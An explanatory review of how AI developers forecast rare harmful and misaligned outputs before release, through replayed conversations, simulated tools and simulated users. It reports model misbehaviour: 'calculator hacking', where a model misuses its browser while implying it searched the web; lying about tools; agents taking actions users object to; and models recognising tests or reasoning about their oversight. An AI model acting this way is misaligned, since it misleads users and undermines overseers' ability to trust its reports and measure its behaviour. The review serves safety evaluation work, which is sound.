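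Across all three releases and 20 categories, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5x. Reusing an earlier model's rates can also score well on both measures, because some categories are always much more common than others and most rates change little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5x for both. The forecasts were within a factor of two in 15 of the 20 categories, compared with 13 for the old rates. But the worst forecast was off by 21x, while the worst of the old rates was off by about 5x. Eight of the eleven forecasts for harmful content were also too low, which is the more dangerous direction of error.

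### Predicting the direction of change

Deployment simulation did better at the simpler task of predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the nine categories with Challenging Prompts, 13 rates changed by at least 1.5x over the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and the prompts predicted 7. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation got 20 right and the prompts got 16.

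The sample is small, and only four of the 13 large changes belong to the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation leads the baseline by five cases. Three are changes in extremism, where no model had failed any of the baseline's prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which counted as a miss. The other two are changes in violent wrongdoing. In the ten cases where the baseline predicted an increase or decrease, it was right seven times and the simulation nine times.

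There is good reason to trust the direction of a simulated change more than a simulated rate. The researchers compared simulated rates for both the old and new models, rather than comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real one. If the simulation halves every rate, the model with the higher real rate still has the higher simulated rate. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the simulation got the direction right although both its rates were too low.

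Williams and colleagues also split the 20 GPT-5.4 categories by how much the real rate had changed. The forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by at least 1.5x, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed by less. They argue that large changes matter most for a release decision, which is reasonable. But the split puts the baseline at a disadvantage, since the old rate is wrong by at least 1.5x in every category of the first group and by less in every category of the second. Nobody knows before a release which group a category will fall into. An evaluator who sees a large predicted change still has to decide whether it is real or an artefact of the simulation, and OpenAI says that occasional large errors make this hard.

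### Calculator hacking and the search for new misbehaviour

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web, accounts for the largest error. It is also the only new misbehaviour that the audit has been shown to catch. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, the audit flagged it, so they conclude that they could have found it before release. The prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5, so replay can expose a fault that the old model did not have.

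For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. In a sample of 200,000 replies, those rates correspond to three or four flagged replies and about seventy, a difference far too large to be chance. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11.0, about a third of the observed rate.

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in such a sample, and the researchers assume that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is weak because it is a single example, calculator hacking, which was relatively common in GPT-5.1.

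OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The observed GPT-5.4 rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 (about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 310), so the comparison provides no evidence about harms that occur once in a million replies.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the old prefixes differ from the conversations that the new model will have. It can also be wrong because the model behaves differently in the test setup than in the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had real conversations, took prefixes from them, and had GPT-5.4 answer these again in the test setup. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ stand for the flagged rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate after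 release. Then:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{old prefixes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{test setup}}$$

The left side is the full forecast error. In the ratio for old prefixes, only the conversations differ. In the ratio for the test setup, the model and conversations are the same, so any gap beyond chance means that the setup failed to reproduce the product. The two errors can cancel and make the forecast right by luck, for example if old prefixes double a rate and the setup halves it.

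The test setup caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5x, so the setup contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21x error on calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was that they had sampled replies through different software from that used to serve real users, a difference they have since removed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search run weeks later may return different results. This could easily cause errors in the estimated rate of a behaviour that consists of misusing a browser.

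The prefix comparison also suggests how much a learned user simulator could have helped. Each model's prefixes contain real users' reactions to that model's earlier replies, so the gap between the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 sets reflects both different reactions and ordinary drift in traffic. Together, these shifted no category by more than about 2.5x. A perfect user simulator could have removed only the part due to users' reactions, leaving the 8x error from the test setup. This evidence comes from one policy change between similar models, though, and drift and reactions may have partly offset each other.

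Drift was considerable even without a change of model. The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast came from 11 December to 31 January, and the outcomes from 12 to 26 March. Williams and colleagues followed earlier models week by week and found that the typical variation within a single model's deployment was greater than the typical change from one model to the next. They now think they should have used only the most recent prefixes. OpenAI also changed its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model, during those deployments, so some of the weekly variation may come from those changes instead of from users.

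OpenAI repeated the check of the test setup in July 2026, with GPT-5.5 answering prefixes from its own traffic. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2x for harmful content, with errors mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour the median was 1.5x, and several errors were too large for chance to explain.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the measured rate of harmful outputs too low. Replay has a clear advantage here because real people wrote the user messages. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test, searched the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested for alignment, and searched the chain of thought for "metagaming",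 which is reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real traffic it wrongly flagged often came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

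All three rates were slightly lower in replay than in real traffic. A reply under the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests a cause. Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, tend to make a model suspect it is being tested, and they may be rarer in replay without simulated tools. If so, replay could also miss misbehaviour that tool errors provoke.

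A learned user simulator loses part of this advantage because at least some of the user messages are artificial. Evaluation awareness is still a problem with newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists it among the limits on what the company's alignment tests can show.

### Simulated tool calls

Replay becomes much harder when the model acts outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, editing files and sending network requests. An evaluator can rarely restore everything those calls depended on, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

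Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tools' responses instead. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 then redid the final turn of each session, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four aids:

- the tool results from the original session, including its failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
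- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The researchers measured realism by giving another copy of GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and asking it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In a later test on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports that Sol, acting as the judge, picked the simulated version 42% of the time.

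A simulator can convince a judge that its sessions are real and still produce rare events at the wrong rate. If one session in 10,000 contains an unusual tool failure that provokes misbehaviour, a simulator that never produces such failures would look equally realistic to a judge. Comparing misbehaviour rates is a better test. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

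Tool simulation is the closest this work comes to a learned simulator, and it succeeded because so much of the original situation was recorded. The simulator could run a command in the saved code and report the result. But the original session helps less when the new model acts very differently from the original model. A user simulator can draw on the earlier messages, but it has no way to check how the person would have answered a different reply.

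### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, the public collection that supplied the training data for UserLM-8b. They took 100,000 of its conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. Estimates from WildChat differed from real rates by an average of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for recent ChatGPT prefixes. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

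Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report larger errors than the paper does for the same method, because they added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. Their average error for misaligned behaviour was 3.6x when the grader could read the chain of thought and 4.0x when it could not, compared with 2.5x and 3.1x in the paper. Across their five models and 19 categories, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

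These forecasts are loose, but the loss of accuracy is surprisingly small given that the prefixes were two to three years old and came from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This fits the finding that old prefixes matter less than one might fear. With WildChat prefixes, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, which gave the old model little chance to influence the user, so the test provides little evidence about long conversations.

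Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate in the six categories most closely related to agentic work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Since nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses probably account for most of that difference.

### How OpenAI has used the method since

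OpenAI had already published estimates of this kind in its cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, under the name "Evaluations with Representative Prompts". It considered a fair comparison of the GPT-5.5 estimates with real outcomes infeasible because it had changed the simulation so much before July 2026, but it promised to make such a comparison possible for future models. GPT-5.4 therefore remains the only release for which OpenAI has published a check of outcome-blind forecasts against measured rates.

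In April, OpenAI estimated a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the July version of the simulation, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the sixfold gap is probably due to changes in measurement.

OpenAI now bases its predictions on comparisons of two simulations. In July it predicted about the same overall rate of harmful content for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5. It predicted statistically significant changes in only two categories, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% and harmful mental-health replies falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two such findings could easily be due to chance. For internal coding work, OpenAI predicted that Sol would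 more often take actions a user would strongly object to, and it saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. In September, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

No independent group seems to have replicated the forecasts, and a full replication would need OpenAI's private traffic. The closest later work, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), describes how the bank Nubank uses simulated conversations to screen customer-service agents before release. Batches of 100 conversations ran in under ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The paper presents simulation as useful for development decisions and does not claim to reproduce production conditions. Even a batch of 100 with no failures could rule out only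 failure rates above about 3%.

### The user's missing reaction

Deployment simulation leaves out the user's reaction to the new reply. The prefix errors for GPT-5.4 are small, so this omission may add little error to estimates of the rates that OpenAI tracks.

The preliminary experiments with several simulated turns brought no meaningful improvement, but they are weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues describe them in one sentence and do not report how they simulated the users, how many turns they ran, which categories they tested or how large the errors were. The test setup may also have hidden an improvement. If the setup makes an estimated rate 3x too low and unrealistic user behaviour makes it a further 1.2x too low, fixing the user behaviour reduces the total error only from 3.6x to 3x, which is easy to miss in a category with a few dozen flagged replies. OpenAI still describes multi-turn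 simulation as a possibly important area for future improvement.

OpenAI validated rates per reply, averaged over all traffic, which can miss harm that develops over a whole conversation. If a new model slowly drew one user in 50,000 into a harmful dependence over twenty turns, the number of people harmed could double while the average rate per reply barely changed. To find out whether simulated users help predict this kind of harm, researchers would have to forecast the share of conversations that go wrong, with and without simulated turns, and compare both forecasts with the share among real users after release.

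## How closely do simulated users match real ones?

Simulated turns can improve a forecast only if simulated users behave like real ones. That can mean that their messages resemble real users' messages, that a chatbot succeeds about as often with them as with real users, or that they rank several chatbots in the same order as real users do. A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

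### How a user model learns from logs

UserLM-8b is a useful example because two groups besides its developers have tested it. Naous and colleagues started with Llama3-8b-Base, which had learned to continue text of all kinds but had no training as an assistant. They then trained it on WildChat conversations to predict each message the real user wrote, given the conversation so far and a short summary of what that user wanted.

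An evaluator needs a summary to direct the simulator to a task, but the summary is deliberately vague because the simulator mostly repeats the details of a more specific one. GPT-4o wrote each summary after reading the whole conversation, so a summary can reflect events that came after the message being predicted. This can cause problems when the simulator talks to a different chatbot.

Preparing the data also changed how often some kinds of request appeared. WildChat contains 478,498 English conversations, but many are near-copies built from templates, and one template occurs in as many as 81,196 of them. Naous and colleagues removed the near-copies so that the simulator wouldn't learn to repeat templates, leaving 384,336 conversations. As a result, the data no longer reflect how common the templated requests were. Training examples were also limited to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.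 Three long replies can reach that limit, so the training data had few examples of how people behave late in a long conversation.

Naous and colleagues measured the fit with perplexity, which depends on the probability that a model gives to each of the $N$ tokens in text that real users wrote:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_{\text{sim}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

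On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. The assistant version of Llama3-8b, prompted to act as a user, had 36.3, and the best competing model had 20.8. This is good evidence that training on logs helps with ordinary messages, but perplexity is an average, so rare messages hardly affect it.

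### Why assistants make poor users

Prompting an assistant model to play a user requires no conversation logs, but the model's training as an assistant makes it a less realistic user. Naous and colleagues told GPT-4o to reveal its request gradually, write briefly and make occasional typos. A detector of AI-written text still rated GPT-4o's opening messages only 3% likely to be human on average, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 90% for real messages. In another test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the chatbot said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer 61% of the time when playing the user, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

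Starting from a base model seems to matter. When Naous and colleagues trained the same user model from the assistant version of Llama instead, the detector's score fell from 80% to 57%. They mention as a risk that a base model may also be more likely to write toxic messages. This could be an advantage when estimating harmful-output rates, since real users write toxic messages too.

The simulators differed most in deciding when to end a conversation. Naous and colleagues compared where simulators and real users ended conversations, using a score that penalises both missed and false endings. UserLM-8b scored 64 out of 100 and GPT-4o mini scored 15. GPT-4o scored 1 because it hardly ever ended a conversation.

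The point at which simulated users leave affects the estimated harmful-output rate per conversation. Suppose real conversations have seven replies, and an evaluator cuts off simulated ones after ten. If every reply carries the same small risk, simulated users who never leave on their own make the estimated rate 43% too high. A simulator trained on logs can learn when people stopped but usually not why, because logs rarely show whether they got what they needed or gave up in irritation.

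### Do the messages look human?

The largest comparison with people is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop by looking up and changing records. In the study, 451 people in the United States played the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

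Human customers wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing customers. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of turns, and people did in 15%. The simulated customers also gave more information at the start and used less accusatory language. In one task, the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the human customer objected, then repeated twice that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different route.

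Zhou and colleagues combined such measures with task success and users' ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. Comparing one group of people with another gave a score of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer, more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

Most of the behavioural measures count words or patterns, so they are approximate. The measure of reactions to errors, for example, counts complaints anywhere in a conversation, even if the agent made no mistake. The human participants were paid to play a role, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove those who had not played it well enough. This may have removed some of the messiest human behaviour, so real customers could differ from simulated ones even more than these participants did.

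Customer service is much narrower than ordinary chat. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 domains, including mental health, job applications and travel. They summarised the user's task in each conversation, then had seven simulators play the user and attempt the task with GPT-4o mini as the chatbot. One simulator was UserLM-8b. The other six were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each tested with a generic persona and with one written for the task.

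They then labelled the messages and used total variation distance to compare how often each label occurred for simulated and real users. A distance of zero means that both had the same mix of labels.

| What the labels describe | UserLM-8b | Closest prompted simulator | Furthest prompted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user is asking for | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Feedback to the chatbot | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
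| Emotion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Personal information revealed | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Prompted users praised the chatbot more than real users did and told it more about themselves. The task-specific persona increased the mismatch in personal information for all three models. This makes sense, because a model told to be a newly diagnosed diabetic is likely to mention the diagnosis, whereas a real patient may just ask what to eat.

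UserLM-8b was closest to real users on most measures, but some of the real conversations came from WildChat, the source of its training data. Real users also expressed sadness much more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM-8b did not reproduce this difference. A simulator could therefore match the overall rate of sadness but express too little of it in the conversations where a harmful reply is most likely.

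The collection also leaves out conversations that matter for safety. Liu, Yun and colleagues took their WildChat examples from its non-toxic subset and chose only conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task. They did not let simulated users leave before the fourth turn. Their results therefore give no evidence about people who leave early and little about people who write abusive messages.

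UserLM-8b did much worse in the customer-service study, where its index was 62.0, lower than that of 22 of the other 30 simulators. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It also expressed certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and included nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per turn as people did. One likely reason is that its training used vague summaries, while tau-bench gives the customer detailed instructions. Training on logs seems to help most when the simulated conversations resemble the logs.

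### Can better prompts fix this?

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users less polite and less forthcoming by changing their instructions, with mixed results. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and displays of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

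A narrower change worked better in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), where telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced some of the largest differences between simulated and human results. A prompt can correct a particular habit, but an evaluator then has to recheck the others.

Cooperative simulated users could make a chatbot look either safer or more harmful than it is with real people. A simulated user who accepts a refusal misses the harmful reply that a persistent person would have obtained, and one who states a dangerous purpose at the start makes the request easier to recognise and refuse. But a user who agrees with everything might encourage a chatbot to support a delusion that a more sceptical person would have questioned. The size and direction of the error probably depend on the type of harm.

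### Do conversations turn out the same way?

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave a higher success rate than people did. The simulator with the highest success rate gave a failure rate of 22.2%, compared with 36.4% with people, so it underestimated an outcome that isn't rare by a factor of 1.6.

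A lower success rate for the assistant does not necessarily mean the simulated user is more realistic. Naous and colleagues had simulated users work through 65 coding and maths tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate of performance, but no people did the same tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it added demands of its own in 44% of conversations, either of which could make an assistant fail.

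For this test, the researchers had also stopped UserLM-8b from ending conversations, discarded messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, and blocked three common opening words. In the customer-service study, all four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions rather than to greater realism. Distinguishing a realistically difficult user from a poor simulator requires results from people doing the same tasks.

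An overall success rate can also match by luck, if simulated users make some tasks too easy and others too hard. Seshadri and colleagues therefore divided tasks into difficulty groups and averaged the size of the difference in each:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b w_b\,\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of conversations in group $b$, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks from tau-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels. With GPT-4o as both agent and customer, the success rates over five runs had been 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% at the six levels, an average of 50%. With people in the United States as the customers, the average was 45.2%. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points, larger than the roughly five-point gap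 between the averages, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages.

On the hardest tasks, where simulated customers had never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time. How the tasks were chosen probably explains part of the first result. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the hardest tasks were probably easier than they looked. This doesn't explain the drop on the 60% tasks, though there were only three of those.

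Zhou and colleagues later used a similar measure on more tasks, and some simulators did well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between two groups of people, but the model was among the worst at writing like a person, with an overall index of 60.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index but a calibration error of 11.9 points. An evaluator who picks a simulator because its messages look human may therefore not get the most accurate rate.

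Claude did well on this test, but the test is imprecise. Each group of people produced only 165 conversations, spread over five difficulty groups, so chance alone would produce differences of roughly eight points. The test can expose a simulator that is badly wrong, but it can't show that one is accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point, let alone accurate enough to estimate a harmful-output rate of one in 100,000.

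Conversations with simulated and real customers may fail for different reasons even when they fail at similar rates. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people, often because of a misunderstanding or because the customer had followed only some of the instructions. A developer who fixed the failures found in simulation could therefore miss the ones that people run into most.

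Both studies count a conversation as successful when the agent left the database in exactly the expected state. The human participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. The comparisons of success rates are still fair, because the same check applied to real and simulated customers, but they don't show whether simulated users were satisfied in the same cases as real ones.

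### Some people are harder to simulate

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most of their nine groups. In the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and the difference remained statistically significant after they accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group.

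The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues used the same simulated results for everyone, so the simulation could not have revealed any difference between the two groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for both Indians and African American Vernacular English speakers. Each of these groups had fewer than 30 conversations per difficulty level, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Differences in the agent's success rate between countries were not statistically significant.

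Simulating each group separately and weighting the results by each group's share of traffic would solve this only if the simulator could imitate each group well, and this study does not show that it can.

### Do simulated users rank models correctly?

An evaluator may only need to know whether a new model is better than the old one. As with replay, the comparison can be right even if both rates are wrong, but the evaluator must at least use the same simulator for both models. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that typically varied by more than three points, so part of the nine-point gap may be noise, but a gap that large could be mistaken for a real difference between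 two agents.

Neither customer-service study can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because people in each study talked to only one agent. The best evidence on ranking comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models. About half were maths tutoring sessions, and in the rest the model helped someone write an email, a blog post or a story. People rated the model from 1 to 10. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks with the same models, and GPT-4o rated those conversations.

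Dou and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They divided the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant with a difficulty level or type of document. When GPT-4o played the user with a detailed profile, the correlation across these groups was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. Without the profile, it was 0.61 and 0.55. GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with people's ratings, so the simulated tutoring sessions came fairly close to the best result this rater could give. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, and a human one cost five to seven dollars.

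This is good evidence that simulated users can stand in for people in some comparisons. But the 27 groups differ in the task as well as the assistant. A simulator could therefore get a positive correlation partly by reflecting that hard maths problems lead to worse tutoring sessions, even if it could not tell two assistants apart. Dou and colleagues also calculated the correlation across just the nine assistants:

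| Simulated user (GPT-4o) | Tutoring, 27 groups | Tutoring, 9 assistants | Writing, 27 groups | Writing, 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Message length only | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Interaction style | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Full profile | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Every simulator, including the one without a profile, ranked the nine assistants in nearly the same order as people did for tutoring, but none did for writing. With only nine assistants, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and the highest correlation for writing among all the versions tested was 0.47.

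Much of this difference comes from the human ratings. In tutoring, the assistants' average ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4. In writing, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, based on 51 conversations each, so the human order among those seven is mostly noise. An ordinary correlation, which depends on the size of the differences as well as the order, was above 0.85 for the simulators in the table. The simulators correctly placed the two Phi-3 models below the rest but could not rank the others.

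Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract each user profile from the real conversation that the simulator would then imitate. A profile could describe how well the person understood each concept, what sort of document they wanted and how they responded to suggestions. No such conversations exist for an unreleased model, so an evaluator would have to take profiles from conversations with an earlier model and hope that they still fit.

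Making the simulated messages more realistic also didn't always improve the ratings. Messages were closest to real ones when the simulator had both a profile and a target length, but for writing tasks, adding the target length to the full profile reduced the correlation across the 27 groups from 0.70 to 0.64. A target length alone did as well as the full profile.

Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to rate 18 assistants, including newer models such as GPT-5. In the writing tasks, 17 received average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, and Phi-3 Medium received 5.57. A developer could use such a test to reject a poor assistant but not to choose between two good ones. The ratings measure how well an assistant helped its user, so two assistants with the same rating could differ tenfold in how often they produce a harmful reply.

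## Can a realistic simulator still get the rare rate wrong?

It can, and by a large factor, because rare conversations barely affect any overall measure of realism. Suppose a simulator is so good that its conversations with a chatbot have a total variation distance of only 0.01 from real users' conversations with the same chatbot. No event can then differ in probability by more than 0.01, and "the conversation contains a harmful reply" is one such event. If $p$ is the real harmful-output rate per conversation and $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated one, then

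$$|p_{\text{sim}} - p| \le 0.01$$

For a failure rate of 30%, this guarantee is tight, since the simulated rate must lie between 29% and 31%. But for a true rate of 0.0001, the simulated rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.0101, so the simulator could miss the harm completely or overstate its rate about a hundredfold. Guaranteeing an estimate within a factor of two of a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would require a distance of no more than 0.000005.

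A distance of 0.01 is also very hard to notice. One common test of realism gives a discriminator, which may be a person or a model, a conversation and asks whether it is real or simulated. When half of the conversations are real, the best possible discriminator is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + \text{distance}}{2}$$

which is 50.5% here, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator would need about 78,000 judged conversations for an 80% chance of showing that this discriminator does better than guessing. Actual judges are worse than the best possible one, so a score close to 50%, like the one OpenAI's tool simulator achieved, puts no upper limit on the distance.

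### What would be enough

A useful guarantee has to limit the ratio between real and simulated probabilities, and it only has to do so for conversations that lead to harm. Suppose that for every harmful conversation $\tau$, the simulated probability is within a factor $c$ of the real one. Adding up over all harmful conversations gives the same limit for the rate:

$$\frac{1}{c} \le \frac{\Pr_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{\Pr(\tau)} \le c \;\text{ for every harmful } \tau \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{c} \le p_{\text{sim}} \le c\,p$$

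The same chatbot answers both real and simulated users, so the probabilities of its replies cancel and only the user's messages matter. The simulator can be badly wrong about people who want recipes, as long as those conversations stay harmless.

This condition is stricter than necessary. It would be enough for the simulator to give each kind of harmful conversation the right total probability, without reproducing each conversation word for word. But the kinds have to be narrow, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

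Even the weaker condition is hard to verify. An evaluator can compute the probability that a simulator assigns to a logged conversation, but not the conversation's probability among real users, because almost every real conversation occurs only once. In theory, a discriminator could help. If the best possible discriminator gives a conversation a 91% chance of being real, that conversation is about ten times as likely among real users as among simulated ones. In practice, a discriminator is trained mostly on ordinary conversations and on few of the harmful kind.

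### A small group that causes most of the harm

Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve a user in crisis, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 2% of those. In all other conversations the rate is one in a million. A million conversations would then include about 21 with a harmful reply, 20 from users in crisis and about 1 from everyone else. A simulator that produces users in crisis a tenth as often, but is otherwise perfect, would give about 3 per million, 2 from users in crisis and 1 from everyone else. Its estimate is too low by a factor of seven, although the total variation distance between the real and simulated user distributions is only 0.0009.

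Training does little to prevent such an error. At the perplexity of 7.4 that UserLM-8b reached on PRISM, a user who writes 100 tokens adds about 200 units to the training loss (100 × ln 7.4). Producing crisis users a tenth as often as they occur adds only about 0.0014 units per conversation on average. Modeling how people ask for help with an email slightly better would reduce the loss more than correcting the rate of crisis users.

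The same error can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harmful replies to crisis users but triples the rate for everyone else:

| Harmful conversations per million | Crisis users | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, real users | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Old model, simulated users | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| New model, real users | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| New model, simulated users | 1 | 3 | 4 |

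The new model produces harmful outputs less often with real users but more often in simulation. So an evaluator who distrusts the simulated rates can't always rely on the simulated comparison between models either.

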